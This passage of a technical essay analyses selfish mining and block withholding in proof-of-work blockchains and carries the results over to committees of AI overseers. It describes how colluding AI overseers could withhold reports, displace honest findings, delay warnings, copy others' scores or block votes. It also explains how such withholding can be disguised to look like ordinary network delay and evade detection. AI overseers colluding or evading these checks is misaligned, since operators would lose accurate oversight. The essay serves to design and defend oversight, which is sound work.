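The condition holds for a large enough k, however small q is. Under honest mining ρ is close to α, and when delays are short q is close to α², so k + 1 must exceed roughly 1/α. A pool with 30% of the power should therefore try to catch up when it trails three blocks to two, and a pool with 10% when it trails ten to nine.

But accidental splits of that length almost never happen in Bitcoin, so the small pool's extra income would be close to zero. Sapirshtein and colleagues did not calculate this income, but they warn that Bitcoin becomes more vulnerable if delays grow, for example because larger blocks take longer to spread. In a protocol where messages are slow compared with the work, long splits would be more common and the gain could matter.

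Delay has the opposite effect on the threshold for selfish mining itself, which rose in the developers' forum simulation described earlier. Both results can be correct because this one concerns a single strategy, while the other concerns whether any deviation is profitable. An analyst who quotes a threshold should therefore also say how much a coalition just above it would gain.

### Several coalitions at once

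*Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* calculates how much mining power separate pools need to profit from selfish mining when they don't cooperate. If each pool may hide up to four blocks and ties split evenly, a single pool needs 26.50% of the power. Two equal pools need 21.48% each, four need 15.5%, and eight need 11%. The threshold falls as selfish pools are added because less honest power remains to compete with.

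The deviating pools are a minority only in the two-pool case, where they together hold 43% of the power. At their thresholds, four pools together hold 62% and eight hold 88%. The 11% figure therefore does not show that a single coalition of that size threatens an honest majority.

The threshold also depends on whether the rivals would keep deviating if it lost them money. *Selfish Mining in Proof-of-Work Blockchain with Multiple Miners* (Leelavimolsilp, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) simulates both cases. When rivals always mined selfishly, the threshold fell as their number grew. When rivals chose whichever of selfish and honest mining paid better, it stayed at one third, because miners too small to profit from selfish mining went back to honest mining. Honest miners with two thirds of the power always prevented unfair gains. These simulations cover only the simple strategy, and they define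 the threshold as the power that guarantees a gain however the remaining power is distributed. This is a stricter test than the one for equal pools, so the figures are not directly comparable.

A more sophisticated pool can exploit a simple one. In *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners*, one pool has 34% of the power and follows the basic strategy, hiding at most two blocks. A second pool needs 29.44% to profit if it also follows the basic strategy, but only about 2% if it chooses its policy carefully. The careful pool cannot see its rival's hidden blocks, so it tracks how likely each possible state is. Much of the time it mines honestly, and in a tie it backs the branch that contains its own blocks. Honest miners also gain from the first pool's losses, so when another deviator is present, α is no longer a reliable measure of what honesty would earn, and a 2% threshold is little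 evidence of harm to the system.

Models with several coalitions soon have too many states to solve exactly. *Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios* (2026) estimates thresholds by simulation instead. It averages five runs of 100,000 rounds at each level of mining power and looks for the lowest level at which a pool's average share of rewards exceeds its share of mining power.

### Bystanders who follow the money

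*Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* considers bystanders who publish their blocks promptly but, when the chain splits, mine on whichever branch they expect to pay more. Unlike honest miners, they respond to small payments, so a withholding pool can attract them by leaving one on its branch. When the branches are tied at one block each, only the pool that found the rival block still has a reason to mine on it.

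How many miners join the coalition's branch therefore depends on how the remaining power is divided. If any payment is enough to sway bystanders, the paper's condition for profitable withholding is that α exceeds the sum of the squares of the other pools' shares. The theorem assumes that each of those pools has less than 43.02% of the power. A coalition with 20% would profit from withholding against eight pools of 10% each, where the sum is 8 × 0.1² = 0.08. Against two pools of 40% each, the sum is 0.32 and this strategy fails, though another might succeed. The largest pool always meets the condition, so under these assumptions no cap on pool size would remove the incentive.

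Bystanders' loyalty to the rules makes a large difference. In the example with eight small pools, the strategy stops paying if bystanders demand more than about 21% of a block's reward to switch. In the paper's data on real pools from December 2022 to August 2024, the largest pool would have met the condition throughout, even if bystanders had demanded 30%.

The paper also considers paying other miners to replace a block that someone else has found, an action missing from the earlier list. The payer risks none of its own blocks and profits later, when the difficulty falls. If any payment can sway the bystanders, this works against the blocks of every pool smaller than the payer. Solving a model that omits side payments cannot reveal such a deviation, however accurate the solution.

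### When another pool strikes back

*Majority is not Needed* (Gal and Szabo, 2023) describes how another large pool could exploit the slowdown that withholding causes. The pool hides all its blocks until its branch is longer than the public one, then publishes them and takes every reward for the period.

Suppose this pool has 45% of the power, a selfish pool has 16.5% and honest miners have 38.5%. While the large pool hides its blocks, the selfish pool has 30% of the remaining power. As in the earlier example, about 21% of the blocks on the public side are discarded, so the public chain grows as if it had only 43.3% of the total power. The pool with 45% will therefore eventually overtake it.

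Gal and Szabo prove that every deviation slows the chain to some extent, and argue that the threat of a counterattack discourages deviation. The threat may well make a small coalition more cautious, but it is a poor safeguard because it depends on a pool with nearly half the power that is willing to break the rules, and a successful counterattack gives that pool control of the chain.

### Rewards that vary from block to block

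The analysis so far assumes that every block is worth the same, but transaction fees can change suddenly. In August 2024, fees rose from 0.14 to 9.52 bitcoins between one block and the next, while the fixed reward was 3.125 bitcoins. *Selfish mining under general stochastic rewards* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2025) models a pool that hides a block only if its value is below a chosen cutoff, so that it risks losing only low-value blocks. When the model combined fixed rewards, steadily accumulating fees and occasional windfalls, the threshold fell by about 22%, which would lower it from one third to roughly 26% when γ = 0. A pool pursuing large windfalls could profit with less than 10% of the mining power.

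The pool's share of blocks no longer measures its income in such a model. Fees accumulate over time, so the analyst has to compute income per unit of time and include the difficulty adjustment explicitly.

Lee (2026), in *Bitcoin After Block Rewards*, finds that when fees are miners' only income, an extra gain of 0.17% of a block's value is enough to make deviation attractive. In a simulation with no countermeasures, miners deviate on more than 70% of blocks. The 0.17% is a gain per block, not a share of mining power, and by the model's formula it equals the expected loss from delaying a block by about one second. In the model, holding back a block reduces its chance of survival by the same proportion for every miner, so the condition for deviating doesn't depend on a miner's power. The result therefore gives no minimum size for a coalition.

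### What to specify before quoting a threshold

An analyst of any protocol, including one for AI overseers, should state:

- **The participants.** Say which members act together, and whether the others are honest, follow profit or are deviating too. Give the distribution of power among them if it affects the result.
- **States and information.** List the situations that can arise and what the coalition can observe in each.
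- **Actions.** Include delaying, abandoning work, catching up from behind and paying others, or explain why they are impossible.
- **Chance and timing.** Give the probability of each event, the delays and the rule for ties.
- **Rewards.** Say whether members care about a share or an amount, whether all work earns the same, and over what period they count their gains.
- **The honest baseline.** Calculate what the coalition would earn by following the rules in the same circumstances, which may differ from α.
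- **The kind of result.** Say whether the threshold comes from one strategy, a search over all policies in the model or a proof, and how much a coalition just above it would gain.

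## What withholding looked like on a live network, and how far it can be detected

For more than a decade, most of the evidence about selfish mining came from models and simulations. In 2025 a pool belonging to the blockchain network Qubic openly tried it on Monero, a separate cryptocurrency designed for privacy. Qubic called the campaign a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025) reconstructed the campaign block by block in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* and found that Qubic never held a lasting majority and earned less than it would have by mining honestly.

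### What Qubic claimed and what it held

Qubic attracted miners by paying them more than Monero did. It sold the Monero coins they earned and used the proceeds to buy back and destroy its own tokens, as Ved explains in *Monero's Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security*. By late July its share of Monero's mining power exceeded 27%, according to The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025), and it planned to stop reporting its computing power after 2 August. On 12 August it announced that it had reached 51%, in a statement quoted in The Defiant's *Monero Faces Network Reorg as Community Split over Qubic's Role*.

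Qubic's community then hired Deshe, one of its harshest critics, to check the claim. In *The Qubic Minority Report*, he found that 250 of the 699 blocks added to the chain in the 24 hours before noon on 12 August, or 36%, paid Qubic's wallet. He estimated Qubic's real share of the mining power at 28% or more, but thought it implausible that Qubic had a majority, because a withholding pool with more than half the power could have overridden everyone else's blocks indefinitely.

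Monero's blocks do not reveal who mined them, so Lee and Kim first labeled blocks using patterns in a field that miners fill in themselves. They then compared their labels with records that Monero volunteers had gathered from Qubic's network traffic. Lee and Kim had first attributed 13,000 blocks to Qubic, and 12,989 of these were also in the volunteers' records. After each week, Qubic also released keys that let anyone confirm which rewards it had received. The final count covers about eleven weeks and 58,944 blocks, of which Qubic mined 13,782, or 23.38%. Its share approached or passed 50% in a few individual hours, but never reached 51% over a full day or week.

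### Why withholding lost money

Lee and Kim could not see when Qubic was hiding blocks, so they looked for stretches of at least four hours with two or more discarded blocks in every hour, and merged stretches that were close together. This gave ten periods, 430 hours in all, in which Qubic's share of the mining power averaged 28.33%. Honest miners almost never built on Qubic's block in a tie (γ was close to zero), probably because its blocks reached them late.

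With γ = 0, selfish mining pays only above one third, so the theory predicts a loss. Qubic in fact did slightly better than the standard formulas predict for a pool of its average size:

| | Predicted (α = 28.33%, γ = 0) | Observed in the ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Qubic's blocks lost | 31% | 25% |
| Other miners' blocks lost | 16% | 15% |
| Qubic's share of the chain | 24.6% | 25.7% |

The average includes five periods, out of ten, in which Qubic had more than a third of the power and should have profited. Its share of the chain exceeded its share of the power in only two of them. The worst result came in mid-August, when Qubic had 38% of the power and should have got 44% of the chain, but got 28%. That period lasted only 132 blocks, so bad luck may have contributed, but Qubic was also wasting its own work. It repeatedly mined two blocks on top of the same parent, although at most one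 of them could stay in the chain. Lee and Kim confirmed eleven such cases in the whole campaign, nine of them between 14 and 17 August, and suspect a failure in how Qubic assigned work to its miners.

Qubic also changed its rule for releasing blocks. In three of the early periods it mostly published when its lead had shrunk to one block, as selfish mining prescribes. In the longest period, which accounts for more than half of the chain blocks in the ten periods, it often published while still two blocks ahead. Publishing earlier secures the hidden blocks sooner but gives up the chance to discard more of the other miners' work. Lee and Kim modelled such a cautious rule and found that it would lower the predicted share from 24.6% to 23.7%.

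Monero adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle continuously, so a withholding pool benefits from easier blocks sooner than it would on Bitcoin. Lee and Kim estimate that this brought Qubic 462 extra blocks in the intervals after the ten withholding periods. Over the periods and intervals together, Qubic still collected only 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 that honest mining would have brought. The loss during the withholding periods appeared under all 80 combinations of settings that Lee and Kim tried for defining those periods.

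Meanwhile, Monero volunteers watched Qubic's internal network. When they saw enough to reconstruct a hidden block, they tried to publish it before Qubic did. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and later by leaving transactions out of the work it sent to miners, so that outsiders could not complete a block in time. Nobody has established whether the volunteers' efforts reduced Qubic's rewards. Their efforts did make the later part of the campaign harder to study, because each countermeasure hid more of Qubic's activity.

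### Gains that block rewards do not show

Lee and Kim doubt that mining revenue was Qubic's only aim. They compare the campaign to a "Goldfinger attack", in which the attacker benefits from damaging the currency. Prices offer little support for the comparison. By 17 October, Monero's price was 1.0% lower than on 1 August, while the price of Qubic's own token had fallen 43%. Qubic may still have benefited from the attention, but prices can't confirm or rule that out.

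The other miners lost about 15% of their blocks in the ten periods even though Qubic made no profit. Credit rules that make withholding unprofitable would therefore not stop a coalition of overseers that withholds for another reason, such as delaying a warning.

### The traces of ordinary withholding

The simplest sign of withholding is a rise in discarded blocks. *Bitcoin Blockchain Dynamics* (2015) models a network in which messages take time to spread. The modelled network discards about 0.5 blocks a day when everyone is honest and about 10.8 when one pool withholds. But a slower network would also discard more blocks, so the rate alone cannot distinguish withholding from delay.

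The pattern of discarded blocks is more informative. Bahrani and Weinberg (2023), in *Undetectable Selfish Mining*, call a position in the chain a "pair" when the pool and an honest miner both have a block there. If network delay causes pairs by chance, a pair at one position does not make another more likely at the next. But a withholding pool that has just produced a pair may well have more blocks hidden, so pairs come in clusters. This happened on Monero, where nearly all discarded branches were one block long outside Qubic's busiest periods, but longer ones became common during them. One reorganisation replaced six blocks that the network had already accepted with a longer branch.

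Timing is another clue, because a withheld block is usually older than its rival. Most of the Qubic blocks that competed with another miner's block carried an earlier or similar timestamp. Miners write their own timestamps, so Lee and Kim checked Qubic's against the instructions it sent to its miners. On average, a new instruction referring to a block appeared 5.6 seconds after the block's timestamp, and they saw no sign of systematic falsification. Deshe also found that the difficulty of Monero's puzzle began to fluctuate much more sharply on 16 July, and cautiously inferred that Qubic had been testing its strategy for more than two weeks before the announced start.

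A withholding pool also tends to place several blocks in a row. Li, Campajola and Tessone (2024), in *Statistical detection of selfish mining in proof-of-work blockchain systems*, counted how often each miner in five cryptocurrencies found two consecutive blocks, and compared that count with the number expected by chance from the miner's share of blocks. They corrected for running many tests. The test flagged few miners in a simulated network with delays but no withholding. The strongest result came from Monacoin, a Japanese currency that reported a selfish mining attack in May 2018. More than 46% of its miners looked abnormal in every period they were active.

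That figure seems too high for withholding alone to explain, since most of those miners are unlikely to have been large enough to profit from it. Li and colleagues suggest that some miners are not fully rational or enjoy risk. Bahrani and Weinberg point out that a miner who favours its own block in an accidental tie will also produce more consecutive blocks, even if it withholds nothing.

An earlier version of the study, *Twisted by the Pools* (2022), applies the same test to pairs of miners. The test flags two miners who look normal separately but whose combined blocks come in too many runs, as they would if the two told each other about hidden blocks. It found two such pairs in Bitcoin, one in Litecoin and many in Monacoin and Ethereum. Two weak signals can add up to a significant one by chance, so a flagged pair is worth investigating but doesn't prove a coalition.

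### A strategy that looks like a slow network

Bahrani and Weinberg designed a form of selfish mining that removes the clusters. In their model, natural delay produces a pair at each position with a fixed probability, independently of other positions. Observers see which blocks exist and which block each one extends, but not when they appeared. The pool aims to produce pairs with the same probability, β, at every position, whatever has happened before.

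To do this, the pool wastes part of its lead. Suppose first that the pool wins every tie and has 40% of the power. With no hidden blocks, it has a 40% chance of finding the first block at the next position. With one hidden block the chance is 64%, because the honest miners would need to find two blocks in a row to get there first, and with two it is 78%. To keep β at 10%, the pool holds back such a block for a contest 25%, 16% or 13% of the time respectively, which makes the chance of a pair 10% in each case. It publishes the others before a rival block can appear.

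If the pool loses ties, it must also publish immediately any block that it needs to win a contest already under way. The share of power it needs follows from a short calculation. Each pair costs somebody one block, and the pool comes out ahead if the fraction of pairs it loses is smaller than α. When β is small, it loses a pair only if honest miners find the next two blocks, which has probability (1 − α)². The strategy therefore pays when

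(1 − α)² < α,

that is, when α exceeds about 38.2%, compared with about one third for undisguised withholding. If observers would accept a much slower network as normal, with pairs at about 13% of positions, 35.9% is enough.

A pool that hides its withholding loses most of the profit from it. With 45% of the mining power, γ = 0 and pairs at 2% of positions, the pool gets about 45.3% of the chain, compared with 65% from ordinary selfish mining. In the version of the model without natural delay, the gain cannot exceed αβ. Observers who know how many pairs a healthy network produces, and who react to a small increase, can therefore limit what a hidden pool takes even if they can't identify the pool.

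The result assumes a single deviating pool, and the strategy conceals only the shape of the chain. Bahrani and Weinberg think it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to imitate the timing of natural delay as well, though they warn that timestamps are easy to falsify. A public pool must also tell its members to keep quiet about new blocks and to build on unpublished ones, and Qubic's instructions gave outsiders much of their evidence. A single owner with a large share of the mining power needs no public instructions, and neither would a coalition of AI overseers that are copies of one model.

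Some protocols make profitable deviation much harder to hide. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a lottery devised for the blockchain Algorand to choose who proposes each block. Roughly, participants compute numbers from the previous winning number, and the lowest published number wins. A participant with several accounts can gain by hiding a low number if another of its numbers would win anyway and give it a better draw in the next round. Participants of any size can profit from this, but it makes the winning numbers too high in some rounds and too low in others.

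Cai and colleagues prove that a participant with less than 38.2% of the stake has no profitable strategy that makes the sequence of winning numbers look honest. The proof requires that participation is steady and that the participant cannot see the others' numbers before deciding what to publish. If the active stake varies by 1% in either direction, an undetectable strategy can win up to 2% more of the rounds.

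### What to record from the start

Lee and Kim began their study when the campaign was already under way, and their own record of Qubic's instructions starts on 26 September. The data from Monero's nodes lacked 93 of Qubic's discarded blocks, which would have been missing from the count without the volunteers' records.

An operator of AI overseers can avoid such gaps by logging events on its own machines, independently of the overseers' reports. The closest equivalent of a discarded block is a finding that earns no credit because another overseer's version prevailed. The operator should keep these findings, which are easy to delete as duplicates.

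| Record | Possible sign of withholding |
|---|---|
| When each overseer received an item, produced a finding and submitted it | Long or selective gaps between producing and submitting |
| Every finding, including duplicates and late ones | More wasted work than usual, especially in clusters |
| The order of credited findings, by member and by pair | More runs than the members' shares would produce |
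| Each tie and how it ended | One group's version prevails unusually often |
| The model, version and operator behind each overseer | Patterns that appear only when related members are counted together |

These figures mean little without a baseline. The operator should measure them under normal load and again when the system is slow, preferably with overseers that have nothing to gain from timing. Otherwise, if a coalition withholds from the first day, the baseline will include its withholding.

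Even then, a clean record is weak evidence of honesty, because a disguised coalition could produce the same statistics as honest overseers. Committees also generate far less data than blockchains. Suppose that 2% of decisions normally involve competing findings and a coalition raises this to 2.5%. Over 1,000 decisions, the expected number rises from 20 to 25, but chance alone often shifts the actual number by four or five in either direction.

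## Which oversight designs are open to the same attack

An operator needs to worry about withholding only if overseers can gain from it. In Bitcoin, that gain depends on four features of the protocol, and most AI oversight designs lack at least one.

### Four conditions

Each block builds on an earlier one (*sequence*). A longer branch can push finished blocks out of the record (*displacement*). A miner can finish a block without showing it to anyone (*hiding*). The number of blocks a day is in effect fixed, so each miner's credit depends on its share of the blocks that stay in the record (*relative credit*).

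When items are not linked in a sequence, a hidden report can defeat only rival reports on the same item. The coalition cannot build a lead that voids several honest reports in a row, so the mining game's formulas, which are based on that lead, do not apply.

If accepted work cannot be displaced, a coalition that holds back a report only delays its own credit. Voting does not guarantee that accepted work stays accepted. *Leader Rotation Is Not Enough* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies blockchain committees in which a randomly chosen leader proposes each block and the others vote on it. A block becomes final only after later blocks have followed it. Until then, a dishonest leader can build on an older block and leave out the previous leader's block, and the rules always favour the newer version.

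Suppose one of nine members does this whenever it leads. In 81 rounds it leads nine times and drops about eight honest blocks, leaving 73. Its share is then 9/73, or 12.3%, instead of 11.1%. It produces no more blocks than before and risks none of them. In chained HotStuff, a widely copied protocol that takes longer to finalise blocks, a dishonest third of the members can cut the honest members' share from 67% to about 38%. Niu and colleagues found that adding randomness to the choice of which block to extend raises that protocol's attack threshold from a single member to 28.5% of members.

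Banning secrecy only partly prevents this kind of attack. *Blockchain Mining Games* (2016) analyses a version of Bitcoin in which miners release each block as soon as they find it but choose freely which block to extend. A large miner may still ignore the newest block and openly try to replace it. The threshold for this is between 36.1% and 45.5% of mining power, and experiments put it near 42%. In a second version, miners must announce each find but can withhold the block itself, which stops others from building on it. The proven lower bound on the threshold is then only 30.8%. An operator who wants the higher threshold should therefore require overseers to hand over their reports, since merely announcing that a report exists may achieve little.

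A coalition gains nothing by wasting others' work unless credit is relative, which is why selfish mining is unprofitable until Bitcoin's difficulty adjusts. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco add that a network whose computing power has stopped growing could drop the adjustment. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) states this no-gain result only for blocks with equal rewards. If some reports earn far more than others, a coalition might still profit by replacing a valuable one with its own. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for settling disputes over the output of neural networks, pays its arbitrators a fixed fee whatever the outcome. A flat fee removes the gain from withholding, but alone it gives no one a reason to examine a case carefully.

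### A review scheme that meets all four

Suppose an AI agent has worked for a month and left a log of 1,000 segments. Overseers review it in order, because nobody can judge segment 41 without knowing what the agent did in the first 40. Each report covers one segment and extends an earlier report. All the overseers work on the next open segment, and the first to finish sends its report to the rest. If two sequences of reports conflict, the operator keeps the longer one. If they are equally long, each honest overseer continues from the report that reached it first. Every week the operator divides a fixed amount of credit among the overseers in proportion to how many of their reports were kept. The coalition's power α is the fraction of all reports that it completes.

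Suppose the accepted sequence ends at segment 40, and the coalition is first to finish segment 41. It tells nobody and starts on 42. If an honest overseer finishes 41 next, the coalition immediately releases its own version, and the following report settles the tie. If the coalition finishes 42 first, it is two ahead, and no honest report on 41 can stay in the accepted sequence.

These moves are the same as in selfish mining, with reports in place of blocks, and each has the same probability and payoff as before. Withholding therefore has a higher payoff than honest reporting under the same condition, α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), where γ is again the tie share. The fixed budget has the same effect as Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment, but without the delay.

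With α = 0.30 and γ = 0.5, the operator keeps 79 of every 100 completed reports. The coalition wrote 26 of those and collects 32.7% of the credit. Of the 21 discarded reports, 17 came from honest overseers, and a coalition report on the same segment replaces each one. The operator therefore discards an honest overseer's work on about one in five reviewed segments. If a discarded report described a flaw that the coalition's report omits, the flaw goes unnoticed unless someone reads the discarded reports.

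The review also takes nearly thirteen days instead of ten, because covering 1,000 segments requires about 1,270 reports. On average, a coalition report stays hidden while the overseers complete 1.8 more reports, which takes about 25 minutes at 100 reports a day. This delay hardly matters for a finished log, but it could matter if the agent is still running. Even with γ = 0, when a coalition of this size does not benefit from withholding, honest overseers lose 18% of their reports.

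The match with mining is exact only if review times are as unpredictable as mining times. A minority of miners gets ahead by luck, and if every report took exactly an hour, no coalition could finish two before the others finished one. But a coalition of overseers could also get ahead by skimming a segment and writing a plausible report in a tenth of the usual time. Miners can't take this shortcut because anyone can quickly check the solution to a mining puzzle. Unless the operator catches shallow reports, the coalition's α will exceed its share of the computing capacity.

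An operator also has little reason to have every overseer work on the same segment. Assigning each segment to one overseer would end the race and the displacement, though a slow overseer could then delay all the overseers behind it.

### Five other designs

| Design | Sequence | Displacement | Hiding | Relative credit | Moves left to a minority | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered review, as above | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withhold, then release | Honest overseers and users of the review |
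| Simultaneous one-shot vote | No | No | Until votes open | Depends on pay | Abstain | Whoever needs the decision |
| Discussion, then a vote | Loosely | No | Yes | Depends on pay | Wait, copy, delay | Members who do the work, and users of the verdict |
| First-finder bounty | No | Only between claims to one prize | Yes | No, if the prize is fixed | Withhold, jump the queue | The honest finder and anyone exposed to the flaw |
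| Randomly drawn committee | Only if decisions form a chain | Only before decisions are final | Possible | Depends on pay | Abstain, delay | The party seeking a verdict |
| Challenge window | No | One challenger can take another's reward | Yes | Yes, if challengers compete for one pot | Wait, copy, outbid | Honest challengers, then everyone relying on them |

In a simultaneous one-shot vote, members submit sealed votes and the operator opens them together. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) builds such a scheme for language models that evaluate one another. Each model posts a hash, a short code that locks in its evaluation without revealing it, and a program on a blockchain verifies the code. Because no vote builds on or replaces another, a coalition cannot accumulate a lead.

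*HotPoW* (2019) replaces Bitcoin's race between branches with quorums of votes, and concludes that selfish mining does not transfer directly to this design. A leader who withholds a proposal only causes the kind of delay that a failed leader would. Members can still withhold votes to improve their chance of becoming leader, since the leader decides which votes count towards a quorum and earn rewards. But an attacker who used the leader's position to exclude other members' votes earned less than an honest member, particularly when quorums were small. In a plain vote, the attacker's main remaining option is to abstain, which can keep a proposal from reaching its quorum.

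When members talk before voting, they can also time what they say. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) uses this design to test collusion monitors. Groups of three to eight AI agents discuss a case on a subject such as hiring or medical ethics, then vote between two options. In some runs, several agents receive secret instructions and a private channel in the first, second or third round. Until they receive these, they have the same information as honest agents, so an early check on their behaviour would show nothing unusual.

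Delay may be the more immediate danger in such groups. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had language models try to agree on a number. Agreement was unreliable even without dishonest members, and became rarer in larger groups or when a few members were Byzantine. Most failures were stalls and timeouts, and few involved a corrupted value. A deadline followed by a vote would prevent some of these stalls. Because the models had no stake in which number was chosen, the experiment is weak evidence about coalitions that want a particular verdict.

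Letting overseers see each other's opinions also encourages copying. On Bittensor, a blockchain network where validators score AI services, validators earn more when their scores agree with the consensus. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators who waited for the others' scores, calculated the median weighted by stake and submitted that. They earned more per unit of stake than honest validators, who sometimes disagreed with the majority, and they saved the cost of evaluation. This strategy requires no minimum share of power. Honest validators subsidise the copiers, and poor services keep their scores for longer. Bittensor can now hide scores temporarily, but it warns that this fails when the correct scores barely change, because old ones are then good enough to copy.

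A first-finder bounty pays whoever reports a flaw first. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) analyses one for financial programs that run in several independently written versions. If the versions disagree, the program stops and pays the bounty. A hacker who finds a bug in one version can claim the bounty, or keep quiet and look for a bug that affects every version, which he could use to steal the program's whole balance. If an honest hunter reports a bug in the meantime, the hacker gets nothing.

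Let V be the balance divided by the bounty, and let g be how many times rarer a bug in every version is than a bug in at least one. In their model, a coalition with a share α of the search effort wins this gamble with probability α/(α + (1 − α)g). Multiplying by V and comparing the result with the certain bounty shows that withholding pays when

α > g / (g + V − 1).

Breidenbach and colleagues use an experiment at NASA to derive an average g of 4,400 for three versions. If the balance is 1,000 times the bounty, a coalition would need 81% of the search effort for withholding to pay. But if the coalition can see an honest claim coming and submit its own first, it collects the bounty even when it loses the gamble. Withholding then pays for a coalition of any size, as long as the balance exceeds the bounty. An AI overseer faces a similar choice when a minor flaw might lead to a major one that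 earns more credit.

Some designs pick a new committee for each case. *EigenAI* (2026) does this to settle disputes over whether an operator ran an AI model correctly. It picks verifiers at random in proportion to their stake, each verifier repeats the computation, and a verdict needs a large majority, such as two thirds. A coalition cannot choose its cases, but with 30% of the stake it will sometimes get more than a third of the seats, enough to block a two-thirds verdict by abstaining.

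If the draw selects a leader instead of a jury, the leader may gain by waiting. *HotStuff-1* (2024) gives the example of a blockchain leader that needs about one second to get a block approved but has four seconds available. A self-interested leader uses all four in case transactions with higher fees arrive. An overseer that chooses which finding to put forward might likewise wait for one that would earn it more credit.

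In a challenge window, a result stands unless someone disputes it in time. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) models a proposer who puts up a deposit and colludes with fewer than half of the challengers. When an honest challenger is about to expose a fraud, the colluders also file a valid challenge to win back part of the deposit. Suppose only the first challenger is paid and the proposer auctions first place. The colluders can outbid anyone because their payment goes to their own side. Honest challengers never recover the cost of checking, and if the winner receives the entire deposit, the fraud costs the coalition nothing. A single colluder is enough, so the mining threshold does not apply to this attack. When every valid challenger receives an equal share, coming first has almost no value, so auctioning first place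 gains the colluders little.

Honest challengers may stop checking even without a coalition. *Looking for Attention* (2025) describes this problem in blockchains that rely on challenges, where fraud is so rare that validators almost never have to act, and nobody can tell a careful validator from one that is merely online. Once enough validators stop checking, a false result can pass unchallenged.

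The mining threshold therefore carries over only to designs with both displacement and relative credit, and the exact formula also requires sequence and hiding. In other designs, an operator who relies on a threshold of one third or one quarter could overestimate or underestimate the risk. A coalition with 40% of a sealed vote exceeds both thresholds but has no finished work to displace. Even a single Bittensor validator, however, could profit by copying. In a plain vote, the danger comes from blocking and timing, and its size depends on the quorum and what members can see before they vote.

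### Operators control overseers, but nobody controls miners

No one chooses who mines Bitcoin. *Majority is not Enough* points out that a selfish pool can easily publish its blocks from many network and payment addresses, and that no one has the authority to expel it. A company that runs AI overseers, by contrast, decides which models to use, what they see and how it rewards them. That control might help the company prevent the same attack, but it may not be enough.

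This objection largely succeeds against the mining strategy itself. A single operator can assign each segment to one overseer, treat accepted reports as final, or pay a fixed amount per report, and any of these removes a condition that the strategy needs. The operator can also deny overseers a shared clock, so that even copies of one model would find it harder to coordinate when they release their reports, and can divide control over the outcome among several agents. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes a hypothetical company whose factories must each dump a pollutant into one of several lakes, where the wrong combination of choices kills the fish. Dividing the choices among three AI agents in a suitable pattern protects the fish against any one rogue agent, and larger arrangements protect against larger coalitions.

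Operators can also punish collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists lower scores, loss of communication channels or shared memory, and temporary or permanent exclusion as penalties. It cites a simulation of pricing algorithms in which collusion almost disappeared as the penalty for charging above the market average grew. But a withheld report, unlike a high price, leaves no obvious sign unless the operator records when each overseer finishes its work.

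Operators also have less control over rewards than it seems. An operator that gives overseers a fixed reward but retires the lowest scorers every month reintroduces relative credit, because one overseer keeps its place at another's expense. Training that favours the best-scoring reviews in each batch has a similar effect, even if nobody thinks of it as a reward.

An operator that knows every overseer's identity still doesn't know which of them act together. The committees that Niu and colleagues studied have known members, yet a single dishonest member could still take more than its share. Idowu and colleagues say that investigators may be unable to tell whether AI agents coordinated on purpose or fell into a profitable pattern unintentionally, and that penalising every sign of coordination would discourage useful cooperation. When outside developers supply the overseers, a developer can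 also change a penalised model slightly and enter it again under a new name.

The objection is weak for systems with no single operator, and there will be many of these. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks for oversight methods that still work when several parties deploy agents and each can observe only part of what happens. On a network like Bittensor, independent validators do the scoring, and whoever sets the rules cannot inspect their machines. Even a company that runs every overseer itself must decide how to handle missing votes, and any rule it picks gives a silent minority some influence.

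## What a minority can force and what it can block

If a committee has n members and an action runs only when at least k of them approve it, a coalition needs k votes to force approval and n − k + 1 votes to block it, since that leaves only k − 1 members to approve. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k by one means a coalition needs one more vote to force approval and one fewer to block it.

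In the committee of nine, a quorum of five means that it takes five members to approve an action and five to block one. A coalition of four that wants a harmful action then needs one honest member to approve it by mistake. Raising the quorum to seven means the coalition needs three honest members to make that mistake, but it also lets any three members block every action.

### Choosing the quorum

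The safety gained from a higher quorum depends on how often honest members are wrong. Suppose two of the nine members collude and always vote for harmful actions and against sound ones. Each of the seven honest members misjudges 10% of proposals, independently of the others.

| Quorum | Votes to force | Votes to block | Harmful actions approved | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
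| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 0.27% | 15% |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.02% | 52% |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 100% |

With a quorum of seven, the coalition is one vote short of a veto, so one mistaken rejection by an honest member gives it a veto.

The best quorum therefore depends on how much damage each kind of error does. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras (2019), in *Weighted Voting on the Blockchain*, assume that approving an invalid block does far more damage than rejecting a valid one. Wrongly approving the deletion of a company's backups is probably also far more damaging than wrongly blocking it. If 5% of proposals are harmful, a quorum of six is better than five once approving a harmful proposal does more than about 103 times as much damage as blocking a sound one. Seven is better than six only when the ratio exceeds about 2,800.

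An operator who can't estimate these costs can instead decide how many failures the committee should survive. Suppose there are c colluders, e honest members who wrongly approve a harmful action, and s honest members who fail to approve a sound one. The quorum must then satisfy

c + e < k ≤ n − c − s,

which is possible only if n is at least 2c + e + s + 1. Nine members with two colluders can survive two honest failures of each kind, with a quorum of five. With three colluders, they can survive only one of each.

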